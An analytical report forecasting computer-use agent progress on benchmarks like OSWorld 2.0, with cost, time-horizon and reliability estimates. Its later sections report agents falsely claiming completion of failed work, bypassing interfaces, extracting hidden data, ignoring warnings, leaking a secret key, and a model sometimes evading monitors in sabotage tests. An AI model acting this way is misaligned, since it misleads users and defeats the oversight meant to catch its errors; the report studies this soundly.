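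*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal et al., September 2026) times agents on identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90 seconds on the short tasks. The students who set OSWorld's human baseline took a median of 112 seconds, so the best agents are now probably faster than people, as well as more reliable, on this kind of work. Astra gains some of its speed by sending several actions in one turn.

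The price per successful task also fell, from about $1.15 to $0.12 in roughly a year. Agent S3 with GPT-5 cost $0.72 per attempt, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort cost $0.11 and scored 91.6%. The comparison is approximate because the newer score includes partial credit and covers only 50 tasks.

OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on long workflows, compared with 75 minutes for the lower-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations of how quickly the models would respond. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes for Astra at high effort, using a different selection of tasks and a different set-up. The absolute time is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but all these figures are below the 1.6 hours a person needs.

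Set-up also affects scores in these comparisons. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 31.5% to 34.0% on OSWorld 2.0 in Aggarwal and colleagues' test, about half of what Meta reported with its own harness. A model may therefore look like poor value on one platform only because the software there doesn't suit it.

At high effort, Astra cost $7.39 per workflow. Of that, $0.71 was for about 14,000 output tokens, at OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million. Most of the rest must have been for input, because an agent has to process new screenshots and its earlier work at every turn. Shorter histories, fewer turns and cheaper reuse of text the model has already processed can therefore save more than shorter reasoning. Simular credits these methods, along with sending simple steps to cheaper specialist models, for Sai's low price.

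Agents can also save compute on repetitive work. Simular says Sai can save its solution to a new task as code and rerun it, so processing the hundredth invoice takes less compute than the first. Benchmarks don't measure this saving because every task in them is new.

Users can also pay for speed. OpenAI's fast mode runs Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price. This helps when someone is waiting for the result, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to finish the task.

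### When inference compute is a continuing driver

The value of the work limits how much anyone will spend on it. If an hour of a worker's time costs $50, a 1.6-hour workflow is worth $80. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of such workflows, so each attempt was worth at most $16.50, even if checking is free, but cost $72. Sai completed 41.7%, which raises the limit to about $33, and costs $14.34. Its users could slightly more than double their spending before they lost money, but they couldn't double it again unless the completion rate rose too.

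Developers usually report leaderboard results at high effort levels, so these scores already include some of the gain from spending more compute. A forecaster shouldn't count that part of the gain twice.

Inference compute can keep raising performance if its price keeps falling, because a user with a fixed budget of $15 per task can then buy more reasoning or more attempts every year. More efficient agents have the same effect, since they do more useful work per token. However, some of that efficiency comes from the better models and harnesses covered in earlier sections. If a forecast already includes those improvements as higher capability, adding the efficiency gain would count them twice.

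The benefit also depends on whether agents can turn extra computation into finished work. On short tasks they mostly can't any more, since Astra fails the same few tasks every time. Extra computation has more room to help on long workflows, as the Opus 5 results show. As a rough guide to the size of the gain, each doubling of attempts in the rehearsal experiment on AppWorld added about 0.14 in log-odds. If the same rate held on OSWorld 2.0, a fourfold fall in price would raise an agent's score from 35% to about 41% for the same money. That gain would be useful but smaller than StateAct's, and it would require a selector that can recognise a correctly finished workflow.

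## Extrapolating the trend and how past forecasts fared

In late 2024, forecasters began publishing predictions of OSWorld scores for specific dates. Those dates have now passed, so comparing the predictions with the actual scores gives some idea of how far to trust the same methods on OSWorld 2.0.

### Dated predictions of OSWorld scores

The best-known predictions come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about rapid AI progress. In April 2025, it predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by "mid 2025", up from 38% for Operator. It also predicted 80% for Agent-1, a model that its fictional leading company develops in late 2025 and releases in early 2026. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a co-author explained that such figures referred to the end of each period, so "mid 2025" meant the end of August. By the same rule,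 "early 2026" means the end of April. The scenario gives the 80% score to the released model, although some readers date it to December 2025, when the model was still internal and had not finished improving.

The first prediction was too high. The best score was 45.2% in mid-July 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% in late September. Agent S3 passed 65% in early October by making ten attempts at each task, and by December it had passed 65% with a single attempt. The second prediction was almost exactly right, since Holo3 scored 80.4% in April 2026. Holo3 is a specialised model, unlike Agent-1, but the general model Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by late June. The July 2025 repair, which came after the predictions, also raised the agents' scores somewhat.

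Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest, by contrast, underestimated progress. Around the end of 2024, when the best score was 24.5%, the survey asked them to predict the best score at the end of 2025. The median of 352 answers was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, but its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 72.6%, which is Agent S3's score with ten attempts per task. The median was too low by 6 or 13 points, depending on which result counts.

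Half of all those who took the survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents were not sceptics. On OSWorld, the optimists tended to see the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more work would solve, while the pessimists thought models would struggle to interpret screens. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 85.8% of those ranges did. This suggests that the respondents knew how uncertain they were, although Epoch AI probably calculated that share before it revised the outcome.

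By June 2025, eleven forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had answered *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024). Their median forecast was 72.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 62.9% and 82.3%. The forecast was nearly perfect, though it came from very few people.

| Forecast | Made | Target date | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
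| AI Digest survey, median | Around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6%, or 66.3% as first recorded |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | End of August 2025 | 65% | 45.2% in mid-July, 61.4% in late September |
| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6%, or 66.3% as first recorded |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | End of April 2026 | 80% | 80.4% |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so there is no simple correction for a new one. The shortest forecast missed by the most. Scores barely moved between Operator's release in January 2025 and July, then rose by 16 points in just over two months. A forecast for a particular month depends heavily on which models are out by then, but over a year or more, the jumps and pauses partly cancel out.

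Reactions to the first miss show how easily forecasters can overcorrect. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* suggested in July 2025 that the early milestones might take about six months from the scenario's publication instead of three. That was a good guess for OSWorld, where Agent S3 passed 65% at six months. But the post also considered stretching the whole timeline by the same factor, and the 80% milestone then arrived on the original schedule. A commenter expected OSWorld scores to level off at around 70% because the benchmark's scripts assumed that changing websites would stay the same, but the best agent passed 90% a year later.

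*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that quantitative measures of AI progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. A forecaster who applied that 65% pace to OSWorld in early 2026 would have expected the 80% score several months later than it came.

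### Straight-line and logistic extrapolation

The web version of *AI 2027* explains that its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight lines, including lines through benchmark scores. The simplest such line assumes that a score rising by three percentage points a month will keep rising at that rate. It eventually passes 100%, the highest possible score.

A logistic extrapolation draws the straight line through the log-odds instead:

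ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the score, t is the time in months, a is the log-odds at the start and b is the monthly gain. This forecast never reaches 100%.

OSWorld's early scores provide a test of both methods. The best model scored 12.24% in April 2024, and Operator scored 38% nine months later. The average monthly gain was 2.9 percentage points, or 0.16 in log-odds. The table projects both rates forward from Operator's score.

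| | August 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 58% | 81% | 90% |
| Logistic extrapolation | 66% | 88% | 92% |
| Best score | 45.2% (mid-July) | 80.4% | 90.2% |

Both lines were far too high for August 2025 and much closer a year later, like the predictions in *AI 2027*. The closer match was also lucky, because the 12.24% score is a poor starting point for a trend. The straight line passes 100%, the maximum possible score, in November 2026, so its accuracy in July is weak evidence for the method.

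### When would an agent complete 80% of OSWorld 2.0?

On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, or −1.35 in log-odds. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% (−0.78) in Snorkel AI's run, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% (−0.34) with modified tasks and grading. Going from Opus 4.8's score to 80% (1.39) requires a gain of 2.74 in log-odds.

The calculation also needs release dates, which Steel.dev doesn't list with these scores but which can be estimated from other records. Opus 4.8's result came with the benchmark's release in late June 2026. Simular was comparing its agent with Opus 5 in August, and XLANG Lab discussed Fable 5.1's results in September. Measured from Opus 4.8, that puts Opus 5 about two months later and Fable 5.1 about three months later, give or take perhaps a month.

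Opus 5's gain of 0.57 over two months is 0.28 a month. At that rate, an agent would reach 80% in April 2027, a little under ten months (2.74 / 0.28) after late June. The line through Fable 5.1 is steeper, at 0.34 a month, and reaches 80% in late February 2027. Straight lines in percentage points give May and March 2027, respectively.

These dates are much less certain than they look. The table shows how they change with a different second score, interval or source for the slope.

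| What sets the slope | Gain in log-odds per month | Date of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 (31.4%), two months apart | 0.28 | April 2027 |
| The same two scores, three months apart | 0.19 | September 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 (41.7%, modified test), three months apart | 0.34 | February 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the newer release (44.3%), two months apart | 0.56 | November 2026 |
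| Claude models on OSWorld-Verified over 13 months, applied from Opus 5's 31.4% | 0.17 | September 2027 |

The fourth row differs from the first only in taking Opus 5's score from the newer release. That mistake moves the forecast five months earlier, to a date that has already passed. Scores from different releases aren't comparable, so *OSWORLD 2.0* advises comparing results only within one official release. The Fable 5.1 line may contain a similar error, and nobody has measured how large it is.

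Chance matters about as much. If the workflows are again treated as a sample and the two scores as independent, the gain of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.32. Raising the gain by one standard error puts the 80% date at the end of December 2026, and lowering it by one puts the date in April 2028. The real error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks. But even repeated runs of one model can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed one fewer workflow at maximum effort (8.3%) than at medium effort (9.3%), although more effort would be expected to help.

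GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks in the benchmark team's run, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% in Snorkel AI's, a gain of 0.92 in log-odds. GPT-5.5 was out by early May and GPT-5.6 Sol by August, so OpenAI's models probably gained 0.25 to 0.3 a month, close to the pace of the Opus line. This is only a partial check, but it makes it less likely that the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was a fluke.

Both pairs of models could still overstate the long-term pace, because they cover the first months of a new test, when developers find the easiest improvements, such as a harness that suits the tasks. The OSWorld-Verified series from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Fable 5 covers more than a year and rises at only 0.17 a month, but the two tests may have different slopes. If a third of that 0.17 came from one-time gains, as in the earlier worked example, the date would move from September 2027 to April 2028.

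The slower series seems the better guide for a forecast of a year or more, and the steeper lines show what could happen if the summer's pace continues. Based on both, the first 80% score most plausibly falls between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The newest entries on Steel.dev's list don't narrow this range. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has a partial score of 70.5% on the offline subset but no binary completion rate.

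Running the latest models under the June settings would help decide between the lines. For early December 2026, the Fable 5.1 line implies about 61%, the Opus 5 line 54% and the slower series 45%. The lowest and highest forecasts differ by about 17 of the 108 workflows, enough for a single careful run to provide evidence for one over the other.

### Time horizons

Forecasters also extrapolate the time horizon, the length of the tasks that agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it mainly from software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the human working time at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to half. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. The underlying curve is

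log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks have an average β of about 0.6. Doubling the length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (July 2025) compared nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics and scientific questions, time horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. Growth was much slower in some fields, such as self-driving, where the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every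 20 months.

The estimate for OSWorld was among the least certain. METR had only overall scores, not results by task, so it had to use the β of 0.6 from software. It suggested that the short horizons were partly due to poor tools, since the OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. Agents have since become much better at clicking, so part of the later growth may be a one-time gain. METR also cautioned that researchers may choose to build benchmarks in areas that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is elsewhere.

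METR's curve also gives a rough estimate of progress since then. If every OSWorld task had the median length, adjusted for human failures as METR did, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 41.4% in July 2025 would imply a horizon of just under 2 minutes. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026 would imply about 21 minutes, which would mean the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

Software horizons have grown at the same rate. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks because the old set could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do software tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly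 every 3.6 months.

Applying the curve to OSWorld 2.0 in the same way gives a horizon of about 20 minutes for Opus 4.8 and about 39 minutes for Opus 5. A 40-hour week is about 60 times as long as 39 minutes, within the 2025 range of 40 to 100. By this crude measure, computer use has kept pace with software but has not caught up. The agreement may be partly luck, since METR warns the method can be far off when an agent's horizon is much longer or shorter than the typical task.

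Forecasts of time horizons for 2026 were too cautious. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's update, published with a month of the year left, put the horizon at about a working week, which is around the forecast's 80th percentile. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. This slowdown had not appeared by November, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year.

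Analysts have more confidence in the growth rate than in the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Analysis choices matter more when few tasks are hard enough to test the best models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models' horizons less.

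The steady doubling of time horizons may also hide uneven increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, agents have just passed the range where progress is easy, and extrapolating their recent pace to workflows of several hours would be too optimistic.

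### Testing a constant failure rate

One explanation of why longer tasks are harder is that they give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which the risk is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then falls exponentially:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, an agent with a 20-minute horizon completes half of 20-minute tasks, a quarter of 40-minute tasks and an eighth of hour-long tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 17 seconds or less, one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon.

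*OSWORLD 2.0* breaks down completion rates by human time, so its results can be used to test whether the failure rate is constant. The last column below shows the predictions of a constant failure rate with a 21-minute horizon. With that horizon, the predicted total number of completions matches GPT-5.5's total in these results, assuming each workflow's length is the midpoint of its band.

| Human time | Workflows | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Constant failure rate |
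|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 48% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 11% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model fits badly. It predicts twice as many successes as GPT-5.5 had on the shortest workflows and far too few on those of one to two hours. The success rate hardly changed with workflow length up to 137 minutes. Over that range, β is about 0.1 for Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-5.5. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when most models have a β below 0.25, because human completion time is then a poor predictor of an agent's success.

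Differences between tasks could explain the flat part. If an agent almost always succeeds at some kinds of work and almost never at others, its average success depends mostly on the mix of tasks, whatever their length. METR found a similar split in software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task could still have a constant failure rate if that rate differs greatly between tasks.

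Such a mixture can't easily explain the drop after 137 minutes, because an agent should still complete the tasks it does reliably when they are longer. If GPT-5.5's true success rate had stayed at 16.7%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of completing at most one of the 38 longest workflows. If the rate had fallen to 12%, a result that poor would occur about 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, completed two of the workflows between 137 and 163 minutes, so the drop may be less sharp than the table suggests. Still, none of the four models in the breakdown completed any of the 17 longest. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that completion on such workflows is close to zero whatever the step budget.

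### Why horizon trends carry over only partly

*OSWORLD 2.0* argues that trends from software carry over only partly to general computer use, because the time a person needs for a workflow captures only part of what makes it hard for an agent. The paper sorted workflows by human time and by the average partial score of five models, counting a workflow as hard for agents if that average was below 0.3. Longer workflows were more often hard for agents, with 76.3% of those that take a person more than two hours counted as hard, compared with 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and 2 hours.

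The mismatch is among short workflows. Of those that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents (an average score above 0.7) and 44.4% were hard. The hard ones include workflows with moving pop-ups and video edits that a person can check by watching the result once. These tasks are short for people because they rely on quick perception, which is difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. On METR's software tasks, success depends much more on how long a person needs.

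Agents did take more steps on workflows that take humans longer, but they were not correspondingly better at the shorter ones. Runs of 301 to 450 steps made up 18.9% of runs on the shortest group of workflows and 42.9% on the longest.

The evidence on short workflows is limited. The percentages fit a group of only 9 or 18 workflows, so the 11.1% that agents found easy is just one or two. Some of the five models were also much weaker than today's best, which lowers the averages. But the flat success rates up to 137 minutes support the same conclusion, and they come from two of the strongest models of the time.

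Software horizons are also limited because they mostly cover work that a script can check. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An employer therefore can't tell from a software horizon of a working week whether an agent can handle a 20-minute job that involves a changing screen or a matter of taste.

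No one has published completion rates by task length for Opus 5 or any newer model. Opus 5 completed about a dozen more workflows than Opus 4.8. If most of the additional workflows were short, agents are catching up on tasks that people find easy, and the horizon would become a better guide to computer use. If some took more than 163 minutes, Opus 5 has passed the limit that held for every model in the June breakdown.

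## How much work agents could do unattended in the near term

Extrapolated scores suggest how often an agent will finish a job. Someone who leaves an agent unattended also needs to know whether it will notice its mistakes and what damage it might do.

### Office tasks that agents nearly always complete

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark of office work in late 2026, but the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to rank them. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, edits the files in the browser and saves them. It works from screenshots, using clicks and keystrokes, and can't open the files directly or read their text from the page's code. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial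 credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. Five of the models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Using code avoids many of these errors because the agent can take the exact value from the file. The leading models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they used code instead of the browser, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90.

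The leading agents are accurate enough to work alone on many tasks that have clear briefs, few files and results that a script can check.

### False reports of completion

Artificial Analysis examined 400 finished attempts that had lost points. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Weaker models probably produced most of these attempts, because the leading ones lost so few points, but the result suggests that an agent's own report is not a reliable check on its work.

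Suppose 10% of an agent's results contain an error, and the agent flags 13% of the faulty results and none of the correct ones. If the user inspects only the flagged results, 8.8% of the rest will still be wrong, which is only slightly below the original 10%.

Rerunning the task is not a reliable fix either. For four models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. An agent that misreads a value may well misread it again when checking its work, much as StateAct's checker repeated the main agent's mistakes.

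Consistent errors make trial runs more useful, because a person who checks the first batch of a repetitive job can find mistakes that would recur. But the trial has to be fairly long. If 30 invoices in a row are correct, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 correct invoices, that upper limit falls to about 3%, if later invoices resemble those in the trial.

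Whether to keep checking after that depends on the cost of a missed error. If a check finds every error, it pays for itself when

e × L > v

where e is the chance that a result is wrong, L is the loss if nobody notices, and v is the cost of checking. At $50 an hour, a five-minute check costs about $4. For an agent that makes an error in 1% of its results, the check is worthwhile only if a missed error would cost more than about $420. A 15-minute check costs $12.50, and for an agent that fails 68% of long workflows, it pays once a missed error would cost more than about $18.

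### Why agents fail at longer work

Agents fail most of the long workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*. To find out why, the paper labels ten kinds of difficulty in the workflows. For each run by three of the models, it records whether the agent handled each difficulty, failed because of it or never reached it.

Agents were weakest at finding and keeping track of information that the instructions don't give directly. In 43 of the 108 workflows, they have to infer an unstated fact, such as the missing employee detail in the expense claim. They have to keep track of many items in 43 workflows and face conflicting or outdated sources in 39. In 10, the task changes while they are working. These groups overlap.

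In one workflow, the agent had to fill in a student visa application, but the evidence of the applicant's finances was missing. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete form instead of asking the user for the evidence. In another, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a plausible bracket in the design program FreeCAD, but got the geometry wrong because they lost track of which dimension belonged to which feature.

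Agents also put little effort into recovery and repair, which made up about 5% of Claude Opus 4.7's activity. These agents failed at least four-fifths of the workflows, so the low share doesn't mean they had few mistakes to fix. Some noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

Later models do better overall, but there appears to be no published breakdown of which of these weaknesses they have overcome. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, the test divided into subgoals, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. They still found models taking actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

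OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at taking in new requirements without losing earlier ones, and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. Earlier agents lacked these abilities on OSWorld 2.0, but Astra's launch results for that test give only an overall partial score.

### Business rules and professional projects

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) offers more direct evidence on hidden information and conflicting rules, because its agents don't use a screen. It simulates 47 business applications, which agents operate through APIs. In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority event and post a summary with both IDs.

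An agent passes a task only if it makes every required change correctly and makes no forbidden ones, such as emailing the whole company. The best model completed 9.9% of the tasks in April 2026. By September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The agents' main difficulty was working out what to do. When Shepard and Salimans added hints about which requests to send, even small models completed roughly 80% to 100% of the tasks. Without hints, models stopped searching too early, looked in the wrong application or processed only part of a list. They also often reported success when they had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

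If GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 72% of its failures, about half of the successes it reported on this test would be failures. Its actual rate of false claims may be lower, since OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's comparison is about claims of what the model can do, which are different from claims that it has finished a job.

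*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, using projects that professionals had already completed in 55 fields, from finance to manufacturing. One example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Agents can use code as well as the screen, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks.

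GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% on this test is an average score that includes partial credit. The model fully completed only 34.2% of the projects, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 later completed 38.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the newer version 1.1 with 47.5%, but that version has a different set of tasks, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model.

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and traced about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so clicking is not the main obstacle here either. The agent often improvised a script because it lacked a specialist's knowledge of how to use the proper software.

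The table compares four models on both tests and on OpenAI's test of unsafe computer use, using the figures OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, tasks completed | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam, average score | 53.6% | 55.5% | Not reported | 59.3% |
| Unsafe computer use, lower is better | 22.0% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

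### Unsafe side effects

An agent can finish a task and still cause harm. In one OSWorld 2.0 workflow, an agent could upload a project successfully but publish a secret access key with it. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 reports such side effects separately, so they don't lower the completion score.

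The team also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, agents bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% they extracted hidden data from a program. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

In OpenAI's unsafe computer use test, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, much lower than the 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions, lowered the rates to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. OpenAI chose the test's tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

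The improvement was smaller in work closer to everyday use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol, compared with a ninefold drop in the unsafe computer use test. The two figures measure different kinds of work, but until there is evidence from ordinary computer tasks, users should expect an improvement closer to the smaller one.

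Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The tests were artificial, but they matter for unattended work, where a monitoring program may be the only oversight.

### Are current methods a dead end?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argues that larger models and more tokens are a dead end for work on real interfaces. The company is developing an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

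Steelman Labs's main observation is that agents avoid the interface. To book a hotel room, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found where the site sends reservations, and submitted one directly. Steelman Labs considers this harder than clicking, and risky because the software wasn't designed for it. It argues that agents use these workarounds because they lack an ordinary user's motor control and reaction time. It therefore proposes separating planning from mouse and keyboard control, which a fast visual model would handle.

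The office tasks are the clearest evidence against this explanation, because the leading agents scored 98% on them without being able to bypass the interface. Agents that are good at clicking may still use code because it is cheaper and more accurate, as Artificial Analysis found when it compared the two for editing files. But working out how an unfamiliar website handles reservations could easily cost more than filling in its form.

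Steelman Labs also relies on WebGames, a set of browser challenges on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse. But *WebGames* (2025) includes search problems, memory tasks and charts to interpret, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate poor motor control. On AutomationBench, agents fail most tasks even though there is nothing to click.

The claim that a very large model isn't necessary has more support. Yutori reports that the small Navigator n2 gets its high partial score on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task. However, n2 is a single model that handles the screen, the command line and code, so its success doesn't support using a separate model for motor control.

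Steelman Labs has a stronger case about screens that change faster than an agent can act, like the moving pop-up in the travel-booking workflow. Such screens are rare in OSWorld 2.0, so overall scores could rise a lot without any progress on them. A fair test would run the same planner on these workflows with and without a fast visual model. Steelman Labs offers a demonstration video of its model but no benchmark score.

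### The case that rapid gains refute the doubts

Many AI developers take the opposite view. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks computer use could mark the start of an "AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but OpenAI once defined it as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people.

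Optimists can point to the speed of recent progress. Steelman Labs cited 20.6% as the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, and Opus 5 reached 31.4% soon afterwards. The best result on AutomationBench roughly quadrupled in five months. Cheaper models improved too. MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows in June, and its successor, M3.1 Flash, is listed at 26.85% on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. Batched actions or a newer release of the test may explain part of that increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

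These results show that current methods can make progress on long tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the same methods will soon make agents reliable. On the log-odds scale, raising the success rate from 20% to 40% takes a gain of 0.98, while raising it from 80% to 99% takes 3.21. Claude models improved on OSWorld-Verified by 0.17 a month, and at that rate going from 80% to 99% would take about 19 months.

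Training aimed at a new kind of test may also explain some of the early gains. AutomationBench's scored tasks are private, but developers can use its 600 public tasks for reinforcement learning. An agent trained on them may learn the business skills the test is meant to measure, or it may mainly learn the kinds of traps the test tends to include.

Larger projects remain very difficult for agents. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal before anyone could hand them such a project without checking the result.

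### Three forecasts for the next year

The forecasts below are for December 2027, on the full OSWorld 2.0 test with settings like those of June 2026. They start from 45%, the completion rate that the slower trend implies for December 2026. Nobody has measured the newest models under those settings, so the table also shows forecasts that start from 35%.

The first forecast assumes that everything that raised scores in the past continues to do so, which gives a yearly gain of 2.04 in log-odds (0.17 a month). The second assumes that a third of this came from one-time gains, as in the earlier example. The third also halves the continuing part, as in the earlier case where slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The last column shows when a 15-minute check at $50 an hour would pay for itself.

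| What continues | Gain in log-odds | From 45% | From 35% | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2.04 | 86% | 81% | $89 |
| Continuing drivers only | 1.36 | 76% | 68% | $52 |
| Continuing drivers at half their pace | 0.68 | 62% | 52% | $33 |

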